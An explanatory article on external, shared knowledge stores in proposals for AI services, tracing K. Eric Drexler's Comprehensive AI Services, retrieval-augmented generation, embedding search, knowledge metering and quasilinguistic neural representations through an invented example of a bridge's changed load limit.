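# External shared knowledge stores in proposals for AI services

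## What is an external knowledge store, and what is an AI service?

An external knowledge store is information that an AI system keeps outside its trained model and consults while it works. It may consist of documents, database entries, or numerical records that only machines can use directly. Many AI products already pair a store with a language model, a neural network that has learned to produce text by training on a very large amount of it.

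Some proposals for advanced AI go much further and would place most of a system's knowledge outside any one model, in large stores that many AI programs share and that people can read and correct. The most developed line of proposals is the work of K. Eric Drexler, an engineer who made his name in nanotechnology and later studied AI at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. His *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) models general AI as an open-ended collection of services, a scheme he named Comprehensive AI Services. The institute's *Language for Intelligent Machines* (2021) outlines his design for quasilinguistic neural representations, which are machine-native counterparts of sentences. His essay *Large Knowledge Models* (2025) describes stores that keep the sources of each piece of knowledge attached to it.

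As an invented example of the basic problem, suppose a road authority keeps a store of records about its roads and bridges. Engineers find corrosion in one bridge and cut its load limit from 40 tonnes to 30. A clerk enters the new limit in the store the same day. The language model that answers drivers' questions finished its training a year earlier, on documents that all gave the limit as 40 tonnes.

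### Two places to keep a fact

A language model contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training adjusts in small steps until the model's output resembles the training text. Whatever the model can produce without outside help comes from these numbers, and researchers call it parametric knowledge. The old load limit is stored there, but no single weight holds "40 tonnes", and the weights that together produce the figure also help to produce countless other facts. In *LLMs and Beyond* (2025), Drexler describes the result as an opaque block of parameters, each meaningless in itself. He argues that such a model cannot tie its statements to sources and that there is no tractable way to correct what it has learned. Developers can train a model further on new documents, but that costs far more than editing a record and may disturb answers on unrelated matters.

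Language models also do worse when the true answer is unusual, because they tend to replace it with a more probable one, as the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich pointed out in a 2024 talk. His slides show a model that puts 75% on California and 25% on Oregon when the right answer is Rhode Island. "We want knowledge bases, not statistical models of knowledge bases," Dietterich (2024) concluded. If a thousand old documents give 40 tonnes for the bridge and one new notice gives 30, further training on all of them could easily leave 40 as the more likely answer.

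In the external store, the limit is a single entry. A clerk can find it, read it, see who changed it and when, and change it again. *From Lookups to Lessons*, a 2026 paper on language models, notes that lookups require extra storage and more computation for each answer. Its method therefore trains a small added memory on information the system has already fetched, so that the model can reuse it without another lookup. But the added memory is again parametric, so someone has to retrain it when the road authority changes the limit.

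### Embeddings and similarity search

A store with millions of entries is useful only if the system can find the right one, and matching words is often not enough. A driver's question, "How heavy a lorry may cross the bridge today?", shares no words with an entry that reads "Load limit 30 tonnes". Systems usually solve this with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a passage, and passages with similar meanings get similar lists. A neural network called an encoder produces the lists, after learning in training which passages belong together. Each list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per number, where the arrows for related passages point in similar directions. Drexler's later proposals rely on this space, which is called the latent space.

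The standard measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. To compute it, one multiplies the lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the lengths of the two arrows:

cos(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

A cosine of 1 means that the arrows point the same way, and 0 means that they stand at right angles and have nothing in common. Suppose, for the sake of arithmetic, that embeddings had only three numbers, which stood roughly for bridges, weights and times. The driver's question might then get the embedding (2, 2, 1). Its length is the square root of 4 + 4 + 1, which is 3. The road authority's store holds three passages:

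| Passage | Embedding | Length | Product with the question | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Load limit on the bridge: 30 tonnes from Monday." | (3, 6, 2) | 7 | 6 + 12 + 2 = 20 | 20 / 21 ≈ 0.95 |
| "Painters will close one lane of the bridge on Sunday." | (4, 0, 3) | 5 | 8 + 0 + 3 = 11 | 11 / 15 ≈ 0.73 |
| "The records office opens at nine." | (0, 0, 5) | 5 | 0 + 0 + 5 = 5 | 5 / 15 ≈ 0.33 |

The load limit wins, the painters come second because they concern the same bridge, and the office hours come last.

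Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with a readable label. In *LLMs and Beyond*, Drexler calculates that a space of 4,096 dimensions can fit more than 10²⁰ arrows with no two having a cosine above 0.15. The cosine of two random arrows in that space typically differs from zero by about 0.016 (one divided by the square root of 4,096), so even a cosine of 0.05, less than three degrees from a right angle, probably reflects something the network has learned.

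Similarity measures what a passage is about, not whether it is true. If the authority had left its old 40-tonne notice in the store, the search would return both the old notice and the new one, because their embeddings would be nearly identical. Drexler also concedes that embedding databases work poorly for large sets of distinct named things, such as two hundred bridges with similar names, and he would pair these databases with ones that record names and relationships explicitly.

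### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model is commonly connected to a store through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches passages from the store and gives them to the model as it writes its answer. The name and general recipe come from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). Earlier systems had mostly copied answers word for word from the fetched passages, and Lewis and colleagues extended the idea to models that write their own text. Their procedure has six steps.

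1. Split. They cut the whole of Wikipedia, as it stood in December 2018, into passages of 100 words, 21 million in all.
2. Embed. An encoder turned every passage into an embedding.
3. Index. They arranged the embeddings in a structure that finds near neighbours quickly, without a comparison against all 21 million.
4. Query. When a question arrives, a second encoder turns it into an embedding in the same space.
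5. Fetch. The system takes the passages that score highest against the question, five or ten of them during training.
6. Write. The system joins each passage to the question and hands the text to the model that composes the answer, often called the reader model. Theirs was BART, with 400 million weights.

The first three steps happen once, in advance, and the other three happen for every question. To score the passages, Lewis and colleagues used the plain product of the two lists and did not divide by their lengths, but the principle is the same as in the table. They then converted the scores into probabilities and combined the passages by this rule, where x is the question, z a fetched passage and y a possible answer:

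p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) × p(y | x, z)

Under this rule, a stale fact in the model's weights can still affect the answer when the store has the correct entry. Suppose the system fetches the load-limit notice with probability 0.8 and the painters' notice with probability 0.2. Given the first notice, the model answers "30" nine times out of ten. The second contains no limit, so the model falls back on its weights and answers "40" nine times out of ten. The total probability of "30" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, which leaves 0.26 for "40". The bridge and these numbers are invented. Most later systems put all the fetched passages in one prompt and write a single answer, so they don't need this sum, but they still draw on both the store and the weights.

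Lewis and colleagues found that both the fetched passages and the model's weights contributed to its answers. On Natural Questions, a test made of real search queries, their system matched the reference answer exactly 44.5% of the time, against 34.5% for T5-11B, a far larger model that answered from its weights alone. When no fetched passage contained the answer, the system still got 11.8% of the questions right, and those answers must have drawn on the weights. The quality of the search also mattered a good deal. Replacing the trained encoders with conventional word matching lowered the score on the development questions from 44.0% to 31.8%, although word matching did better at checking factual claims, which tend to be full of names. All of these models are small and old by now, so the pattern matters more than the percentages.

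Google's AI Mode and AI Overviews compose answers from web search results, so they are effectively forms of RAG. By May 2026, AI Mode had over one billion monthly users, according to PPC Land's *Google AI Mode hits 1 billion users* (2026), and AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion, according to PC Gamer's *AI Mode has been a revelation, our biggest upgrade to Search ever*. Many companies are also exploring RAG as a way to connect their own databases to language models, according to a survey in DBTA's *RAG Emerges as the Connective Tissue of Enterprise AI*.

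### AI services

Drexler's proposals assume that many different programs, which he describes as AI services, will consult a store. An AI service is an AI system understood by the bounded task it performs for a user or another system. In the talk *Reframing Superintelligence*, which shares its title with his later report, Drexler (2018) explained a service as doing something that someone wants, in bounded time and with bounded resources. His favourite example is translation, where the task ends once the text has been put into another language. A good translator needs to know a great deal about history, chemistry and human motives, but this does not make the task open-ended.

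Services can use other services. The road authority might run a route planner for hauliers, a program that checks permits for heavy loads, and an assistant that answers drivers' questions. When a driver writes in Polish, the assistant would call a translation service, making it a client of that service.

Writers on AI risk have more often imagined a single artificial general intelligence (AGI), an agent that can learn any task, improves itself, and acts in the world to pursue its own goals. That one system has all the abilities, including the ability to acquire new ones. In Drexler's model, the collection of services is general as a whole because it includes services that develop new services, and no single service has to be able to do everything. For example, the program that builds a route planner is separate from the route planner, which need not change while it works.

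An AI service can be an agent. Drexler counts a self-driving car, which plans and acts, as a service because its task ends when the passenger arrives. He admits that there is no clear boundary between safe services and dangerous agents. This is a weakness in the definition, since a task can gradually become longer and broader until its bounds hardly limit what the system does.

*Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after the report, faults it for neglecting foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report had left the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task. Strictly speaking, the definition of an AI service still holds, because it concerns the task and leaves open how the system is built. But the criticism does change what one should expect of the services.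 If the route planner, the permit checker and the assistant all run on one foundation model, all three inherit the same outdated figure of 40 tonnes.

### Four properties of the store

In the proposals, a knowledge store should be external, inspectable, correctable and shared. Ordinary retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has each of these properties to some degree, but rarely as much as the proposals require.

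A knowledge store is external if its contents are kept outside the weights of the models that use it, so people can add or remove entries without training a model. The authority's database is external, but the trained memory in *From Lookups to Lessons* is not.

A store is inspectable if a person can look up an entry and learn what it holds and where it came from. Lewis and colleagues stressed that people could read and edit their store because it consisted of plain text. Drexler would rather keep knowledge as embeddings, which he thinks can express more than words. In *Large Knowledge Models*, he proposes attaching sources to each embedding, so a clerk could trace the bridge entry back to the engineers' report. However, the clerk could not understand the embedding itself without some form of translation.

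A store is correctable only if its entries can be changed and those changes affect what the services do. Lewis and colleagues tested this with 82 political offices that changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia as its store, their system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 version it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the store and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% and 4%. Replacing the store changed most of the answers without retraining, although about three in ten were wrong even when the store was up to date.

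If the route planner, the permit checker and the assistant all consult the same entry, the clerk's change from 40 to 30 reaches all three at once, but so does a typing error that turns 30 into 300. Drexler expects many competing stores, some of them private, rather than one universal store, and he regards that variety as protection against a single point of failure.

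## Where did Comprehensive AI Services place knowledge?

In Drexler's 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS), the main example of a service with broad knowledge is machine translation, which holds its knowledge in the trained weights of a neural network. The report does not propose one large store of knowledge that all services share. Drexler wrote it to argue that very capable AI need not be a single agent, and he discussed knowledge only where it bore on that argument. Still, many of the parts that his later proposals use are already in the report, spread across several numbered sections.

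### Broad knowledge in the weights

One way to keep an AI system harmless is to limit its knowledge. Drexler accepts in section 21.2 that tight limits could restrict what a system can do, but adds that some useful tasks need knowledge of indefinite scope. His example is again translation, where he expected developers to build in more knowledge of the world as quality improved.

Drexler drew on Google's translation systems of 2016 and 2017. Google's researchers trained one of them on tens of millions of sentence pairs. They then trained a single network to handle 12 language pairs with 278 million parameters, no more than the version for one pair had used. In this network, sentences with the same meaning had similar embeddings whatever their language, and sentences with different meanings had embeddings that were far apart. Drexler concluded in section 21.5 that the network represented meaning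 in a form largely independent of any particular language. His later proposals would put representations of this kind into a store, but the translation systems used them only as an intermediate step between the input and output sentences.

A still larger Google system had 137 billion parameters and divided the work among thousands of small networks called experts. A managing component passed each fragment of a sentence to a few experts, which came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning during training. Drexler imagined later systems with experts in chemistry, history and mathematics. He did not expect clean boundaries between them (section 21.7), because a network that translates chemistry textbooks would do better if it could draw on one that had learned from mathematics texts. So a chemist who found a mistake in such a system would have no entry to correct.

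Drexler thinks the translator is safe because of its task. In his 2018 talk, he described the system as a mathematical function that takes in one string of characters and gives back another, however much knowledge goes into the result. In section 21.8, he expects many other tasks to follow the same pattern, though he leaves open how many. He also warns that similar knowledge could create enormous risks if autonomous corporations used it to maximise profit without constraint. Drexler makes a good case that broad knowledge does not by itself turn a service into a dangerous agent, but his argument does not help anyone find out what the service has got wrong.

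### Control over what goes in

Section 9 begins with the fact that deep learning produces networks whose inner workings people mostly cannot read. Drexler thought it unwise to assume that this would change, so he looked for control at the boundaries of a component, where developers decide what information it receives. Information that is absent from all of a system's inputs, in both training and use, will also be absent from its internal workings and outputs (section 9.3). A clever system can infer some of what developers withhold, but there are limits. Drexler's example is that nobody could derive a Wikipedia article from knowledge of physics without any knowledge of language.

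In section 9.4 he extends the point to groups of components, since a component cannot pass on information it does not have. If the road authority's route planner never receives the drivers' names, no other service can get them from it, even if the two exchange messages in a code that no engineer can read. Digital systems also keep their memory physically separate from their processing, so developers can let a service complete a task without learning anything lasting from it.

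The idea appears in Drexler's earlier work as knowledge metering, which means controlling the information a system receives while it learns. In *MDL Intelligence Distillation*, Drexler (2015) developed it for a much harder situation. He assumed that AI systems could improve AI rapidly and without a clear limit, that their contents were opaque, that people would use them anyway, and that nobody had fully solved the problem of controlling them. MDL stands for minimum description length, a principle that favours the most compact specification of a system. His plan separates what a system has learned from its ability to learn.

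1. Developers direct the AI's skill at improving AI towards a new target, the smallest system that can still learn anything well. Vocabulary and history drop out along the way, because they take up a lot of room and are easy to teach again.
2. They teach copies of this nearly empty learner, starting with general lessons on how to learn and going on to one specialist field. They can meter and audit everything that goes in.
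3. They restart each specialist from a saved copy, called a checkpoint, so that it does not carry information from one task to the next.
4. They combine several specialists into a system that can solve larger problems.

A specialist that designs hypersonic aircraft, for example, would need to learn structural mechanics, heat and aerodynamics, but its teachers would leave out language, politics and geophysics. Metering knowledge can work because so much of it depends on accidents of history. A learner of any intelligence that had never encountered a human language could not guess whether to expect a Chinese, English or Klingon dictionary. The method is weakest for everyday knowledge of the world, where Drexler admitted that how much a system could infer "may be extraordinarily hard to judge". He also warned that people might combine safe specialists into a risky system.

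Section 12.7 of the 2019 report carries these measures over to CAIS. A figure there lists metering to limit the scope of a system's information, distillation to limit its quantity, and restarts to control what the system retains.

The 2015 text also makes an exception that is closer to an external store. Under a more relaxed policy, Drexler would let specialists accumulate knowledge from their tasks if it took a standard, compact form, such as a mathematical theorem, a digital circuit or a new mechanical design. Other systems could presumably reuse such results, and people could check them. However, all of his examples come from fields with exact notations, which most human knowledge lacks.

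Metering limits the knowledge each service gets, so it is in tension with a large shared store unless the operator decides which entries each service may read. The route planner, for example, could have access to bridge limits but not to personnel files. Access is easier to restrict for separate entries than for knowledge in a model's weights.

### The claim about outside resources

Section 9.5 matters most for the later proposals. Drexler claims there that a system trained with access to an efficient external resource will not develop an equivalent capability of its own under the right optimisation pressures. The system will then have to use the resource whenever it needs that capability, and an observer will be able to see it do so.

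His examples are vision systems and models of physical processes, both of which are skills. The proposals for external stores require a further step, which is to apply the claim to facts. A skill such as recognising a lorry in a photograph takes a whole network to perform, so a developer saves a lot by having it done once and well. A single fact, such as a load limit, takes up very little room in a model with billions of weights, so leaving it out saves little.

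The condition about optimisation matters most, and Drexler explains it in section 8. A racing car optimised for speed can't carry a load of passengers, because every extra seat would slow it down. Similarly, if developers penalise a system's use of computing resources during training, the system will tend to lose whatever its task does not require. Drexler notes in section 8.5 that this penalty need not match the real price of the resources, and that developers can set it higher on purpose to shape the system.

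But the same pressure can push knowledge into the weights. Suppose, with invented figures, that training penalises a model 50 units for the capacity to hold one fact and 0.01 units for each lookup. The two penalties are equal at 5,000 lookups. A load limit that drivers ask about 100 times would incur 1 unit in lookups, so optimisation would leave it in the store. The name of the country's capital, which might come up a million times, would incur 10,000 units, so the model would do better to learn it. Even under ideal pressure, one should expect the model to learn common facts and look up rare ones. A higher penalty on internal capacity would raise the number of lookups at which learning a fact is better, but would not remove that threshold.

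The claim also concerns a system that has access to the resource while it trains. Developers usually train a language model to predict text without a store, so the model has already learned many facts by the time they connect one. Adding a search tool to a finished model does not meet Drexler's condition. He reported no experiment in support of the claim in section 9.5, so it needs testing on models that train with a store from the start.

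If the claim holds, it would make the behaviour of opaque systems easier to follow. In section 9.7 Drexler imagines a system that organises food production. Such a system would be expected to call services for preparing and delivering food. A call to a service that helps to synthesise nerve poisons for delivery in food could trigger a warning, even if the people monitoring the system didn't know how it had decided to make the call. The same reasoning would apply to the entries that a service reads from a store, and it is part of the safety case for such stores.

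### Learning pooled across many machines

Section 16 discusses knowledge shared by many systems, using self-driving cars as the example. A car that learned only from its own journeys would take a very long time to encounter every unusual situation. A manufacturer can instead collect the experience of the whole fleet, train one model on all of it, test the new version and send it to every car. Drexler reckons that a fleet of N cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would need, and that the training cost per car is also divided by N. Tesla was building about 100,000 suitable cars a year when he wrote.

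Pooling lessons helps just as much with human supervision. Suppose a driving system needs a person's advice once for each of 500 unusual situations. A car that learned alone would need advice 500 times, which no owner would tolerate. A fleet of 1,000 cars that pooled its lessons would also need advice 500 times in total, an average of once for every two cars.

Fleet learning still puts the lessons into the model's weights, and the cars share them by downloading the next version of the model. The model contains no record that would show an engineer which journey taught the cars to brake at a certain junction, and the company would normally have to retrain it to remove one mistaken lesson. Drexler's later stores have the same economic appeal, but they would let someone correct the mistake directly.

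### From external memory to query, key and value

Section 37 surveys ways to combine neural networks with conventional software, including external memory. Drexler observes in section 37.6.7 that networks have limited room for representations, a serious problem when they must process long sequences or represent indefinitely large bodies of information. Researchers had responded by attaching memories that conventional software could write to and search. In some systems the network stored embeddings in such a memory and later looked for the nearest ones, which let it recognise a new category after one or a few examples (section 37.7.1). Drexler names capacity as the advantage. He does not suggest that people should read these memories or that several services should share one.

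In section 39, Drexler uses the nearest-neighbour search differently, to find a service that can handle each request. Thousands of narrow services would need this to work together as a general intelligence. He pictures a space of tasks in which similar tasks lie close together and each service covers a region of the space. He calls the search mechanism proximity-based access. The query is an embedding of the current task, each key is a precomputed embedding of an item the system might need, and the value is the item itself.

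Suppose that a driver writes to the road authority's assistant in Polish.

1. Before any request arrives, the authority's engineers give each service a key. The keys for translation, route planning and permit checking lie in different parts of the space.
2. The assistant turns the job at hand, "translate this message from Polish", into a query in the same space.
3. The system compares the query with the keys, usually by cosine similarity.
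4. It follows the nearest key to its value, the translation service, and passes on the driver's message.

This works only if requests and services have compatible embeddings, so Drexler proposes training the two together (section 39.9). A task's embedding would reflect the kind of task, its subject, the form of output and practical constraints, such as how quickly the answer is needed and whether safety depends on it. If a request falls in a gap between tiles, the system can pass the task to a service that builds new services. That takes longer and uses more data and computing power the first time.

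A key can point to almost anything. The first three rows of the table come from section 39. The last describes RAG, which came a year after the report and fits the same pattern.

| Use | Query | Key | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a service | Embedding of the task | Embedding of a service | The service |
| Recognising a kind of image from one example | Embedding of the new image | Embedding of the labelled example | The label |
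| Recommending products | Embedding of a customer or search | Embedding of a product | The product |
| RAG | Embedding of the question | Embedding of a passage | The passage |

Drexler came close to what the last row describes. Section 39.8 mentions many uses of shared embedding spaces, including research that answered questions by matching them to factual statements. He also had evidence that such searches could run at large scale. One algorithm found 100 near neighbours among more than ten million embeddings within milliseconds on a single processor, and the Chinese retailer Alibaba used it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

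When the values are embeddings, the system can retrieve several and add them up, weighting each by how well its key matches the query. This suits shades of meaning but can go badly wrong with exact facts. If the road authority's store held load limits as plain numbers, the old notice of 40 tonnes and the new one of 30 would match a driver's question about equally well. A weighted average would then give about 35 tonnes, which is not the limit in either notice.

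Section 39 therefore describes a way of finding things, mostly services. It does not settle whether knowledge belongs inside or outside a model, because neural networks perform the same operation internally. Drexler points out in section 39.7 that one can describe even an ordinary network layer as comparing an input with stored keys, in this case rows of weights.

### One model for almost any task

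The main objection to CAIS since 2019 is that a single foundation model can transfer its knowledge to almost any task. Drexler had doubted that developers would take this approach. In section 17.4 he found it implausible that training one undifferentiated system would be the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, and noted that researchers had trouble transferring skills even between similar video games. In section 8.3 he wrote that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path, but people now use the same language model to translate letters and suggest routes.

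Training costs explain much of this. Suppose that automating a task from scratch cost $1 trillion, while a general model cost $999 billion to create and $1 billion to adapt to each task. Building ten separate systems would cost $10 trillion, while creating the general model and adapting it to ten tasks would cost $1.009 trillion. Developers still have a reason to specialise, because large general models cost more to run than small ones. They may therefore compress an adapted model to make its task cheaper to run.

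Foundation models undermine section 9.3's account of where knowledge is held more than section 21's. Drexler expected systems to reliably lack skills far from their tasks, so that one could roughly judge what a service contained from the work it did. This inference fails when the permit checker is an adapted foundation model that has learned from much of the public web. Knowledge metering can also do little unless developers train on carefully selected data or remove knowledge afterwards. Section 21's argument from translation holds up much better, because a language model that translates a letter and stops has used very broad knowledge for a bounded task.

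In 2023 Drexler reviewed the report section by section and conceded part of the objection. He wrote that he had envisioned specialised systems for specialised services, but language models had shown that one general technology could provide many, from medical question answering to writing code. He now held that general ability makes specialisation easier, since developers can fit a broad model to a narrow role with further training or a suitable prompt. He also accepted that the new models had considerably weakened, though not destroyed, his argument that a single general system would be harder to build than a collection of services. He thought general agents might be easier to develop than he had expected.

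He changed his mind less about knowledge. He counted foundation models as a broader form of the pooled learning in section 16, and he took them as evidence that a system can have broad knowledge of the world and still focus on its task, even if the methods for keeping it to that task are flawed. He also judged current applications consistent with section 9. That seems too generous to the part of section 9 that infers a system's contents from its task, although the point about withheld information still holds. His review skipped sections 26 to 37, which include the passage on external memory.

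### An older plan for shared knowledge

The 2019 report does not propose a body of knowledge that many contributors read and extend, but Drexler had proposed a related idea in a 1980s essay, a system for publishing hypertext, or documents joined by links. According to a review by Breeden, Drexler wanted the system to help people form intellectual communities and build consensus. Breeden thought it would also break down barriers between disciplines on questions that need several of them, such as acid rain and nuclear winter. He added that the design was more complex than the web pages that existed when he wrote the review, and that nobody had yet built it.

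Others who worked on hypertext had similar ideas. Miller (1994) wrote in *The Open Society and Its Media* that media matter because "it is in media that the knowledge of society evolves". He drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's defence of open societies and argued that hypertext could strengthen the advantages of open media over closed ones. In both plans, people would write and read the knowledge in ordinary language. Drexler's 2021 design would give AI systems their own shared medium, which would hold embeddings instead of sentences.

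## What are quasilinguistic neural representations, and how would a corpus of them work?

A quasilinguistic neural representation (QNR) is a graph, meaning a set of linked nodes, in which the nodes carry embeddings. The embeddings take the place of words and the links take the place of grammar, so a QNR can do for machines roughly what a sentence does for people. A QNR corpus is a large store of these graphs that AI systems can search, correct and extend.

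Drexler developed the idea in a 175-page report, *QNRs* (2021), and summarized it in a two-page prospectus for the Future of Humanity Institute. In 2022 he connected it to AI safety in a forum post, *QNR prospects are important for AI alignment research*.

Drexler began from a weakness of the language models of the time. They could learn from enormous amounts of text and write fluently, but what they wrote did not form a body of reliable knowledge. Human knowledge grows because people write down what they have worked out, and others read, check and build on it. Drexler calls this full literacy and thinks machines need it to match competent people.

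Machines could in principle write in English, but Drexler objects in *QNRs* that natural language has a poor syntax and a vocabulary that is not differentiable, so it does not allow the small adjustments by which neural networks learn. Training can move an embedding one per cent of the way from "bridge" towards "viaduct" and measure whether the move helped, whereas English has no word at that point.

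### From a sentence to a graph

Suppose the road authority's engineers write, "Engineers found corrosion in the bridge and cut its load limit to 30 tonnes." A QNR of this sentence could have seven nodes and seven links.

| From | Link | To |
|---|---|---|
| found | who | engineers |
| found | what | corrosion |
| corrosion | where | the bridge |
| cut | who | engineers |
| cut | what | load limit |
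| load limit | of what | the bridge |
| cut | down to | 30 tonnes |

The table shows the nodes as words only so that people can read it. In a real QNR, each node would be an embedding, which Drexler expects to be learned in training rather than designed by people. The node for the bridge could represent that particular bridge, including its age and appearance, whereas the word "bridge" applies to any bridge.

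An English reader has to work out whether "its" refers to the bridge or the corrosion, but in the graph the load limit links directly to the bridge. Drexler expects such links to make the meaning of each part depend less on distant parts of the text. The word "and" is harder to translate. Most readers will infer that the engineers cut the limit because of the corrosion, although the sentence leaves this implicit. A translator could add an eighth link for the reason or leave it out, and the choice would matter if someone later asked why the limit had changed.

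Drexler claims that QNRs can express everything that natural language can, and more, because embeddings can stand for any word as well as things that no word captures, and graphs can represent any sentence structure as well as structures that no sentence has. His example for embeddings is that points in a space of about 100 dimensions can specify human faces so finely that a writer would struggle to describe how two neighbouring faces differ. His example for graphs is a map of which proteins interact in yeast cells.

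The argument is valid, but being able to express more than text does not by itself make a medium better for reasoning. A photograph of a page can show every sentence on it and more, yet it would be a poor choice for this purpose. Machines must also be able to learn the medium, and to find and combine things in it. Drexler separately makes the stronger claim that QNRs can greatly outperform natural language in practice. He leaves its defence to the long report, and the prospectus has no measurements to support it.

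### Counting the bytes

Embeddings take up a lot of storage. If each has 1,024 numbers and each number takes two bytes, one embedding takes 2,048 bytes and the seven nodes of the bridge sentence take 14,336. The English sentence takes 76 bytes, one for each character. In a footnote to the prospectus, Drexler suggests a fixed vocabulary of embeddings that all the graphs share. For each node, a graph would then store only the number of its embedding in that vocabulary.

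Suppose the list has 2²⁴ entries, or about 16.8 million. Three bytes can identify any entry, so the seven nodes take 21 bytes. Each link needs one byte for its type and another for the two nodes it joins, so seven links take 14 bytes. Drexler adds that functions could stand for common arrangements of links. If the arrangement in the table were common enough to have its own two-byte code, that code would replace the 14 bytes.

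| Form of the bridge sentence | Bytes |
|---|---|
| English text | 76 |
| Graph with full embeddings | 14,350 |
| Graph with positions in a shared list | 35 |
| The same, with a code for the arrangement | 23 |

The shared list takes about 34 gigabytes. Each 35-byte graph is 41 bytes smaller than the English sentence, so the savings would offset the list only after roughly 840 million sentences of this length. The Wikipedia passages that Lewis and colleagues searched would come to only about 150 million such sentences. Compactness therefore favors QNRs over text only in very large stores.

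Using the list also reduces precision, because each embedding must be rounded to the nearest entry. "30 tonnes" and "31 tonnes" could easily be rounded to the same entry. Storing exact values as ordinary numbers that the node points to would be safer.

### Learning to write graphs

Drexler proposes training networks to translate natural language into QNRs and back, on several tasks at once. In one exercise, a network would read the bridge sentence, produce a graph, and rewrite the sentence from the graph alone. In another, it would write the sentence in Polish. The graph is the only route from input to output, so errors in the output show what the graph has lost. Training can adjust the whole system, including the part that writes the graph, because engineers can make graphs differentiable and embeddings already are.

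Reproducing the same sentence is a weak test because a network could pass it by making one node for each word and copying them out in order. Translation makes this harder, since Polish orders and inflects words differently, and each further task strengthens the pressure on the network to record meaning. Unlike Google's multilingual translator, a QNR system would keep the representations it produced along the way.

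Drexler would also train networks on cloze exercises, in which they fill gaps in graphs. Some language models, such as Google's BERT, learned by filling in missing words, but in a QNR the gap is a piece of meaning. The network might have to predict the embedding of a hidden node for corrosion from the rest of the graph. Word prediction counts "rust" as a mistake if the original had "corrosion", but a predicted embedding can be scored by how close it is to the original, so that "rust" might get 0.9, "a crack" 0.7 and "geese" 0.1 (invented figures).

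The gap can also be much larger than a word. If the exercise hid all of the engineers' findings, the network would have to infer why an authority might cut a load limit. Drexler hopes that such exercises would teach networks to reason about high-level abstractions. But a network that learns its own embeddings could predict every node perfectly by giving them all the same embedding. The translation exercises prevent this, because no network could recover the sentence from seven identical nodes.

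### From text to a searchable corpus

Once trained, the networks could translate existing text into a corpus. To show that the scale is feasible, Drexler compares the roughly 300 billion words used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 with the more than 30 trillion words a year that Google's translation service was processing in 2021. At that rate, the service would get through GPT-3's training text in less than four days. Translation into graphs would probably cost more per word, especially if other networks checked the results, but a corpus of this size still looks affordable.

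Storage is not a serious obstacle either. If every 14 words take 35 bytes, as in the bridge sentence, 300 billion words take 750 gigabytes. The search keys would take far more. Alibaba's product recommendation system, which the prospectus cites, searches embeddings of 160 numbers each. At that length and two bytes per number, keys for 21 billion sentences would take almost seven terabytes.

A search would work much as it does in RAG, but would return graphs with their links intact. Drexler points out that similarity alone is a poor way to connect the parts of a statement. The embeddings for "engineers" and "bridge" need not be close to each other, and only the links record that these engineers dealt with this bridge.

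Drexler would keep constantly used skills and common sense in neural networks and move detailed knowledge into the corpus. He found it implausible that training a trillion-weight model was the best way to store the 824th digit of pi, although language models had memorised pi that far. His 2019 claim about outside resources leads to a similar division, with common facts in the weights and rare ones in the store.

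### Comparing and merging statements

A corpus translated from millions of documents will contain many statements that repeat, complete or contradict one another. Drexler proposes sorting them out with approximate unification on a soft lattice, which relaxes an exact operation from symbolic logic.

Suppose the authority has a memo that gives the new limit without a date, and a notice that gives the date without the limit. With capital letters for unknown values, they could read:

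limit(bridge, 30 tonnes, X)

limit(bridge, Y, Monday)

Unifying two statements means filling in their unknowns so that they become identical. Here X becomes Monday and Y becomes 30 tonnes, and the result is limit(bridge, 30 tonnes, Monday). The opposite operation, generalisation, keeps only what the two statements have in common, which is limit(bridge, Y, X), meaning that the bridge has some limit from some date.

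These operations rest on an ordering from specific to general. Statement t₁ is at least as specific as t₂ if some substitution σ for the unknowns turns t₂ into t₁:

t₁ ≼ t₂ if and only if t₁ = t₂σ

An ordered set is a lattice if any two of its members have a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound. In this ordering, unification gives the greatest lower bound, the most general statement that is at least as specific as both. It therefore combines the memo and the notice without adding a claim that neither contains. Generalisation gives the least upper bound. The memo cannot be unified with the old notice, limit(bridge, 40 tonnes, X), because no substitution can make 30 equal 40. For such cases, mathematicians complete the lattice with a bottom element that stands for contradiction.

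Exact unification is too strict for statements that come from ordinary documents. If one document mentions "lorries" and another "trucks", a program that compares symbols finds a mismatch, and unification fails. *Lattice Operations on Terms over Similar Signatures* (Aït-Kaci and Pasi, 2017) extends unification and anti-unification to symbols that are similar but not identical. Neural versions compare embeddings instead of symbols. *Soft-Unification in Deep Probabilistic Logic* (Maene and De Raedt, 2023) explains how systems can use this comparison to learn logical rules through training.

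In an invented example, "lorries" and "trucks" have a cosine of 0.97, and "river crossing" and "bridge" have one of 0.88. A program could score the match by its weakest pair, which gives 0.88, or multiply the two, which gives 0.85. The choice matters more for longer statements. Ten pairs with a cosine of 0.95 each score 0.95 by the weakest pair but only 0.60 by multiplication, so with multiplication a long statement might fail a threshold that a short one passes. Maene and De Raedt include well-defined scores among the properties that soft unification should have and earlier systems lacked.

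In Drexler's version, an unknown value can also carry a partial constraint that later evidence narrows. If one inspector reports that the bridge can bear between 25 and 35 tonnes, and another that it can bear at least 30, unifying the reports leaves a range of 30 to 35 tonnes.

Soft comparison works badly for exact values. The embeddings for "30 tonnes" and "40 tonnes" might easily have a cosine of 0.95, higher than the 0.88 for "river crossing" and "bridge". A program that relied on similarity alone would then merge the old limit with the new one more readily than it merged two names for the same bridge. Numbers, dates and proper names need an exact comparison as well as a soft one.

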